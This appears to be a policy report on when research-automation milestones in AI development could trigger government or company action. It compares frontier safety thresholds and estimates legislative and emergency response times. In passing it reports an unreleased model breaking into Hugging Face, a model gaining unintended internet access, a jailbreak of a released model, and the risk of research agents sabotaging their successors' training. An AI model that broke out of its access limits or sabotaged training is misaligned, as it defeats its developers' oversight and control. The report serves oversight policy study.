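# When Research Automation Milestones Can Trigger AI Policy: Capability Tests, Internal Deployment and Measured Acceleration

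## What a policy trigger needs from a milestone

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, including collecting training data, writing and debugging code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year (cited in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026). People still direct the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the research institute RAND, reports that no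 disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, gives two reasons for a government to care how a company does its research. As AI takes over more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if the research speeds up, everyone has less time to react to the results. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software as the classic route, in which AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next model, and that model improves them further. Whether such a loop would accelerate or stall is disputed. Some of the workshop's participants expected very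 fast progress, while others expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the pace of everything else.

Policymakers can write a rule despite that dispute by using a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a stated action when it is met. People who expect a plateau can accept a burdensome measure that begins only if a certain sign appears, because they do not expect it to take effect, while people who expect an explosion get the measure in the case they fear. AI companies already write such conditions into their safety frameworks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the word "tripwires" for capabilities that would call for strong and possibly expensive safeguards.

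The condition that triggers a policy has to be checkable, and "recursive self-improvement" is not, because its definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues apply the term as soon as AI systems begin contributing to their own improvement, so a company whose model debugs its successor's training code may already qualify. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. Under that definition, the policy might take effect years later or never. A trigger therefore needs a milestone, meaning an observable event that serves as a proxy for the change people care about.

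### Three kinds of milestone

A capability test measures what a model can do on set tasks, and an evaluator can run it before anyone puts the model to use. For example, the milestone might be that a new model reproduces the main results of half of a set of fifty machine-learning papers. The company sees the result first, outside evaluators see it if the company gives them access, and anybody can repeat the test after a public release. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as leading signs because a model has an ability before people adopt it. A pass establishes little more than that the model can do these tasks under test conditions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that benchmarks leave out the vague goals, messy feedback and coordination between projects that real research involves. A rising score can therefore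 show that automation is getting closer, but not how much progress remains.

Many people describe test results with a time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes or a whole day.

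Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. For example, a company might let a new model start training experiments on its computers without an engineer approving each one. The company knows when this happens, but outsiders may never find out. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and Toner and colleagues describe the information that companies volunteer as patchy. Researchers often begin using a model before its public release, so the milestone can pass while outsiders are still discussing the previous model. Deployment is good evidence that people who know the model well trust it with real work, but weak evidence that the work goes faster. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed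 software developers down in some cases.

Measured acceleration is an observed rise in the rate of AI progress over an earlier baseline. For example, a company's newest models might gain as much in six months as their predecessors gained in a year. To make that comparison, an analyst needs a single scale for all the models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and an analyst can plot the scores over time to find the rate of progress. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

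Anyone can do this for released models from public results. For models that a company keeps to itself, the analyst needs the company's consent, which may come with conditions. METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data in 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the rate because most research happens inside the companies.

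Acceleration is normally the last of these milestones to appear, because AI has to be in use, the use has to speed up research, and the research has to yield models with higher scores. Measuring acceleration shows that the pace has changed but not why, since a company that doubles its stock of chips may progress faster with no help from AI. AI-attributable acceleration is the part that AI assistance causes, and an analyst can estimate it only after accounting for computing power, staff and everything else that grew in the meantime. Anthropic's threshold requires both a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI, according to the paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

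### Leading and lagging signs, false and missed alarms

Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the change it should signal, as orders for new machinery tend to fall before a recession. A coincident indicator moves with the change, and a lagging indicator moves after it.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. Toner and colleagues class signs from inside companies as trailing, which is right for research automation. For example, AI could sideline human researchers well before a company changes whom it recruits or dismisses. But the same change in hiring may still come before harm outside the company. A model that excels at AI research might need costly new data and much trial and error before it can do anything remarkable in biology or manufacturing, and Toner and colleagues note that this lag could leave time for policy. The workshop's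 participants disagreed about whether to expect such a lag or whether the model's skills would carry over at once. Trigger designers therefore need to specify the outcome they fear before calling any sign early.

A trigger gives a false alarm when someone judges its condition met although the change that matters has not happened. It misses an alarm when the change happens but the condition stays unmet. Capability tests can produce both errors. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions taken from public sources can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, which can cause a false alarm. They also warn that models quickly saturate evaluations, and a test on which every new model gets full marks cannot detect the next advance.

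A milestone's wording can also cause missed alarms. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated R&D was very low, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A trigger that requires AI to do all of the research would not be met during such acceleration.

Lowering the test score that triggers a policy reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. How many false alarms a government can tolerate depends on the policy being triggered. A reporting duty that starts too soon creates some extra paperwork, but halting a company's main training run too soon does a lot of harm and may make officials reluctant to act the next time.

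### The timing condition

An alarm can also be correct and useless, because it comes too late for anybody to act on it. Four quantities decide whether this happens. One is the time from the milestone to the feared outcome. Detection delay is the time from an event to the moment somebody can establish that it happened. Disclosure delay is the time from detection to the moment the body that must act is told. Response time runs from that moment until a measure is in effect, and so includes any arguing about whether to act. Then:

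usable warning = time from milestone to feared outcome − detection delay − disclosure delay

A trigger can prevent the outcome only if usable warning is at least as long as the response time.

In a hypothetical case, a government fears that a company will develop a model capable of disabling power grids before the company has secured its computers against thieves. The government has a security standard ready but needs six months to bring it into force at the company. The table lists three milestones on the way to that model, with all figures in months. The last column assumes that AI progress runs twice as fast, which halves the time between each milestone and the outcome but leaves the delays unchanged.

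| Milestone | Time to outcome | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Usable warning | Usable warning at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes a research test | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Company uses the model in its research | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Progress measurably speeds up | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

At normal speed, the capability test leaves four months to spare, internal deployment leaves none, and measured acceleration comes too late. At double speed, all three come too late, and the government learns of the acceleration two months after the outcome. Usable warning shrinks faster than the interval it comes from because the delays are fixed. For the test, the interval halves while the warning drops by 70%. The delays might shrink a little if a faster company also released and tested models more often, but quarterly reports would still arrive only every three months.

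Some of these numbers are easier to change than others. If the government required the company to report internal deployment within two weeks, usable warning at normal speed would rise from six months to nine and a half, even if measurement did not improve. At double speed the same rule would give four and a half months, still short of six, and only a quicker response would close the gap. Laws take years to pass, so a trigger of this kind can only set off measures prepared in advance. Chan and colleagues make the wider point that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

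In real cases the time to the outcome is a forecast, and a design that only just works at the median forecast fails in about half of the futures forecasters consider possible. For some dangers, the time between milestone and outcome is zero. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. That exposure begins on the day of deployment, so the only useful milestone is a test that comes earlier.

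In the one real case with dates, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible on 5 November 2026 that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public waited sixteen weeks for that outside judgment, though a regulator with standing access to Anthropic's data might have had one sooner. Anyone who plans to rely on published reviews should allow for a delay of about that length.

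### Warning early and confirming a change

A single indicator can rarely both warn of a change early and confirm that it is underway. A warning has to arrive before the change, when it might still not happen. Confirmation depends on the change's effects, which take time to build up and more time to separate from chance and other causes, so conclusive evidence tends to arrive too late to prepare.

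Toner and colleagues order research tasks from software engineering, through running experiments, to generating ideas and setting strategy. Only tests of ideas and strategy bear directly on full automation, and data from them may not appear until shortly before it arrives. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for either. Tests of the earlier tasks give far more notice, but policymakers would have to infer from them how models will do on the later ones. As a partial substitute for direct evidence, they suggest tracking how fast models progress from one kind of task to the next.

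Confirmation is also hard to agree on. Someone who expects a plateau can attribute rapid gains in coding to coding tasks being unusually easy to specify and check, while someone who expects an explosion can blame a stall on clumsy software around the model that the next version will fix. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence in these ways. Both camps therefore need to accept the wording of a confirming condition before the results are in.

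Some proposals already use different milestones for different purposes. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) distinguishes a dangerous capability threshold from the early warning signs that help detect it, and recommends that companies that observe the signs pause development unless they have protective measures in place. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds and attaches measurable indicators and recommendations to each. METR's November review found that models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold but that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be set low enough that models cross it before the danger is high.

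Pairing indicators also helps if they fail for different reasons. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI in more of its high-stakes research decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work. Either trend alone could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in policy or a stricter reviewer, but together they would be a reason for serious concern. A trigger that requires both trends will produce fewer false alarms than one that either trend can set off, but it will also be slower because it has to wait for the second sign.

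## The thresholds AI companies have written for research automation

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, a set of protocols meant to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic include thresholds for research automation. These thresholds are voluntary, and a company can reword its own, as Anthropic did three times between February and July 2026.

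Most of the thresholds consist of alternative clauses, and meeting any one is enough. Here, a clause is leading if a company can find it satisfied before AI assistance has made progress markedly faster, and lagging otherwise.

### Clauses about what a model can do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This describes an effect on staff, but OpenAI can estimate it by testing the model on engineering tasks before anyone relies on the model, so in practice the High level is a capability threshold and a leading indicator.

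A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI gives a "leading indicator" and a "lagging indicator" for this threshold. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, objects that models already outperform people on narrow research tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing these models from such an agent. Without such a criterion, OpenAI decides when the indicator has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

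The other companies describe the replacement of people more concretely. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the Critical Capability Level for automation if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a similar clause for models that can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". A model that could replace the whole staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Amazon's February 2025 framework also sets its threshold at full replacement of human researchers.

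All of these clauses are written as leading indicators, since a company could in principle test for the ability before using it. They may still give little notice, because research could speed up well before full replacement.

### Clauses about the pace of progress

OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold is a generational improvement, such as the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation every four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations, or made fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress, before it met this condition. The indicator could therefore confirm explosive progress that was already under way, but would be little help in preparing for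 it.

Both indicators appear to have remained in force through 2026, though perhaps not for much longer. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model, and evidence that another model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason for urgency. The company was still applying the old thresholds on 1 September and seems to have published no replacement by the end of November.

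OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of milestone, though it is not in force. *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published in late November, calls for all developers to share thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company can calculate perplexity while a model is still in training, so it would be an early signal. But it measures general ability, and a regulator could not determine from perplexity alone how much research a model was doing.

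In the September 2025 wording, Google's acceleration level applies to a model that has been used to speed up AI development and has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates. A model therefore reaches the level only after internal deployment has had this effect, and Google decides how much acceleration counts as substantial. The company revised the framework in April 2026 and added Tracked Capability Levels, which are reached before critical ones, in certain domains. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but its machine-learning research levels are all critical. Google does not seem to have revised the framework again in the second half of the year.

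Anthropic's pace clause is the most exact of the three. It has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is with two rates, the one it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering substantially caused the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

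Doubling the rate means making two baseline years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Because both rates must double, the threshold is twice the higher one. Suppose a company scores its models on an index, and its best sustained pace before AI did much of the research was 15 points a year. If the company has since bought more chips and would expect to gain 18 points this year without AI help, it has to gain 36 to meet the threshold.

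Anthropic reworded the clause in July 2026 to settle a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose chips become scarce, and the same company makes 15 points with AI but would make only 7 without it. AI has more than doubled the pace, but the pace is no higher than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this, because the trend might continue if the shortage kept offsetting the help from AI. This is sensible for a threshold aimed at runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a poorer guide to human control over research, since the threshold remains unmet even though AI accounts for more than half of the progress in the example.

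### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic added its first AI R&D threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models able to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level covered a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Anthropic therefore already had a test of pace before 2026. It has since dropped the lower level, and its remaining clause on replacing researchers now concerns the whole research staff.

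Anthropic had struggled to apply the lower level. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company's February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

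Two weeks after the February determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, probably in part because AI R&D-4 was hard to judge. Another likely reason is that the threshold didn't fit its purpose well. Anthropic writes that it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and whether a model could do a junior researcher's job is only indirect evidence of that. Progress is more direct evidence, and a company can plot it over time.

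The new test also required judgment. The first version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities. The two can differ widely, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. After the July revision, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

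Dropping the entry-level test removed the earlier of two warnings, because a model could replace junior researchers well before the company's progress doubled. The remaining warning may also come late. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had admitted it did not always recognise a significant acceleration immediately.

The word "expect" also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did this in November 2026, when it based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The clause is a lagging indicator when Anthropic waits to observe a doubling. Acting on an expected doubling gives earlier warning, but outsiders then have to trust or reproduce the forecast. Anthropic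 notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences, but version 3.4 contains none for research automation.

### Who decides and what must follow

The table sets out the clauses of the three companies. The Google rows follow the wording of September 2025.

| Trigger | Type | Baseline | Who judges | How often | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
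| OpenAI, High: impact of an engineer for every researcher | Capability, leading | Researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Review before each new stage, from training to release | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research agent | Capability, leading | None stated | As above | As above | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
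| OpenAI, Critical: a generation in one fifth of the time | Effect, lagging | Pace in 2024 | As above | After several months at that pace | As above |
| Google, acceleration level | Internal deployment and effect, lagging | Historical rates | Internal governance body | Early-warning evaluations | High security; approved safety case before general release |
| Google, automation level | Capability, leading | Google's own teams at similar cost | As above | As above | As above |
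| Anthropic, replacement | Capability, leading | Whole research staff, cost within a factor of five | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report every three to six months | Roadmap goals; risk reports with external review |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Effect, lagging if observed, leading if expected | Higher of two rates without significant AI help | As above | As above | As above |

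In every row, the company assesses itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, finds that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate body must approve Google's safety case, an argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before general release. That is late for a danger that arises while a company uses the model in its own research. Google DeepMind (2025) recognised this problem in September 2025 and extended its approach to large-scale internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels.

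According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), staff may take a determination to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, under the oversight of a board committee. When OpenAI documented GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators. Government institutes and specialist firms checked the biological and cyber categories.

OpenAI has written the most severe consequences, but nobody has seen them applied to self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The only precedent for a Critical finding is in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI paused a significant number of workloads related to Astra, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical and, in *Path to Astra*, described stronger safeguards for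 its release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The pauses were partial, and OpenAI wrote the details of its response after the capability had arrived.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment at its threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. The commitment includes no general pause, and Anthropic treats the goals as targets to grade itself against, not as hard commitments. The goals include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and a system that finds weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished a version of the last goal, focused on chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap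 Updates* (2026), and it had launched the security projects by April. Some of the work meant to follow the threshold was therefore complete or underway before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

The threshold does add some duties. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions. It must also delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic recommends far more for the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but does not commit to following these recommendations alone.

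The reporting schedule can also add to the delay in disclosure. Each risk report covers events up to a date as much as 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so a threshold crossed the day after that date could go unreported for almost seven months. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the company's overall research pace could double without this being evident in any one model. Zinner notes that in the document accompanying the newest Claude model, dated one day before the November determination, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

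### Usage figures without limits

No clause in the table is based on internal deployment alone. Anthropic's policy comes closest in another section, with a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies, which might manipulate the training of their successors. Its risk reports must also cover any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but the policy gives no numerical cutoff for either condition.

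*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported by October. Both companies report contributor productivity. Anthropic also reports the role of AI in its research, its own ability to intervene in what AI agents do, and the resources the agents use. OpenAI also reports the speed of experiments, the success rate of agents, and how often people had to step in. By Anthropic's count, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of its R&D work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed a value at which any of these measures would trigger limits. Anthropic's twofold test does not supply one, because it concerns the rate of progress and would remain unmet if AI did nearly all the work at an unchanged pace.

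Some researchers doubt that a useful numerical threshold exists. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. This objection is stronger against a threshold that would halt development than against one that would only trigger an outside review. If Anthropic had promised such a review once AI did a quarter of its research with only high-level supervision, the review would have been due by August 2026, about three months before the company declared its twofold threshold met. However, anyone who proposes a quarter now has the benefit of hindsight.

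## How long governments and companies take to respond

Recent AI laws, government orders and company pauses have left enough dates to estimate the response time of different kinds of measure.

The response time for a law should start on the day officials learn of a problem, but legislatures seldom record that day. The estimates here start from the first proposal instead, so they somewhat understate how long lawmakers take.

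### Four AI laws

The EU AI Act covers many kinds of AI and includes duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 cover only the most advanced of these, known as frontier models, and require their developers to disclose safety practices and serious incidents. The last column shows the total number of months from proposal to the first date on which authorities can enforce the duties on frontier developers.

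| Law | Proposal | Final vote | In force | First enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 37 + 2 + 24 = 63 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 8 + 4 + 0 = 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 3 + 19 + 0 = 22 |
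| Illinois SB 315, disclosure | 3 February 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 4 + 7 + 0 = 11 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | 3 February 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 4 + 7 + 12 = 23 |

A bill's filing date can be earlier than the start of the proposal it becomes, because a legislature can put new text into an old bill. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) records a separate bill with the same title as the eventual act, filed on 3 February 2026, which is a better starting date for the proposal. Digital Policy Alert records that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

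The twelve-month figure for California also understates how long the state took. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the first committee vote on SB 53 on 25 March 2025, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) shows the Senate accepting the Assembly's changes on 13 September. Counting from the proposal of SB 1047, California took 23 months.

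The delays came at different stages. The EU took three years to agree on a text. New York's legislature voted within about three months, but the governor signed the act only in December 2025, and another year will pass before it takes effect. Illinois moved quickly partly because it had earlier laws to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised, though Illinois added a requirement for independent audits. A legislature could shorten the wait after the vote, but developers would then have less time to prepare and regulators less time to hire.

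The United States Congress has not passed a comparable law, so it has no response time to measure. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, bears directly on research automation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic co-author is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects Democrats to press for such rules but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president can veto them.

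### Orders, delegated acts and company pauses

The fastest government response so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Two days later Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then imposed export controls on both models. The administration's letter arrived shortly after 5 pm, about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of the jailbreak, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

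The government could move this fast because it used powers it already had. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, even if it happens inside the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so the ban on foreign users led to a shutdown for everyone. The rule also covers a company's foreign employees, so it could restrict some internal deployment, though it would not stop American staff from using a model for research.

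Acting quickly had drawbacks. A lawyer quoted by Herrera and Nolan thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter against the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit obtained through the jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is right, the order was a false alarm.

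No predefined condition triggered this response. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The warning reached the White House on a call that Amazon's chief executive had scheduled about something else. A predefined trigger would have made the timing depend less on luck, and officials could have decided in advance what evidence they needed.

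Emergency powers offer another quick route. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to collect reports within 90 days from companies training the largest models, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written to mobilise industry for war. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it, so neither companies nor regulators could count on the duty lasting.

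A delegated act lets the European Commission amend certain details of a law without new legislation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use one to change the amount of training computation above which it presumes a model poses systemic risk. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission also needs time to draft the act and consult on it, but this is still much faster than passing a law.

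Companies can stop their own work without any legal process. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which means the pause began on 20 September, the day of the incident.

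The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A company can respond within a day, but it also decides when it has done enough.

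All of these fast responses followed a security incident, which happens on a known date and is rarely disputed for long. Research automation increases gradually and its effects are open to argument, so a government or company would probably take longer to act on it unless it had agreed beforehand what would count as grounds for acting.

### Response time in doublings

Months mean little without a sense of how much AI changes in the meantime. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model that took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index held it for a median of about seven weeks. Recent estimates, which researchers dispute, have time horizons doubling about every four months. To convert a response time:

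doublings = response time ÷ doubling time

growth in time horizon = 2^doublings

SB 53 took effect twelve months after it was proposed, enough time for AI time horizons to double three times at a rate of one doubling every four months. If the best model had a four-hour time horizon when a similar law was proposed, the best model would have a 32-hour horizon when that law took effect.

| Response | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Seven-week leads |
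|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 63 | 16 | over 50,000-fold | 39 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | 23 | 5.8 | 54-fold | 14 |
| New York RAISE Act | 22 | 5.5 | 45-fold | 14 |
| California SB 53 | 12 | 3 | 8-fold | 7 |
| EU delegated act, after adoption | 3–6 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.7- to 2.8-fold | 2–4 |
| Defense Production Act reporting | 3 | 0.8 | 1.7-fold | 2 |
| OpenAI, from disclosure to news of the pause | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 0.6 |
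| Export controls on Anthropic; OpenAI's September pause | under 0.1 | about 0 | none | 0 |

The figures show how far a similar response would fall behind if it began today and the trend held. They overstate growth during the EU's debate, because time horizons grew more slowly then. At an older estimate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would double nine times in 63 months, growing about 500-fold. If AI research accelerates, the figures will be too low. At a doubling time of two months, time horizons would double six times, growing 64-fold, by the time a law as quick as SB 53 arrived.

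Growth in time horizons does not mean that a law is obsolete. A time horizon describes tasks, mostly in software, and a model that works eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. A new leader on the Epoch index may be only slightly better than the old one, and a law that covers every developer above a certain size still applies when the leader changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point using an inequality, in which the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to respond. The inequality does not establish that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a company can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready.

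The conversion is most useful for ruling measures out. In the hypothetical power grid case, the earliest milestone gave ten months of usable warning at normal speed and three at double speed. None of the four laws went from proposal to enforcement in ten months. A delegated act could fit into ten months, but into three only if it was already drafted and nobody asked for an extension. An order under existing powers would fit into three months.

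### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

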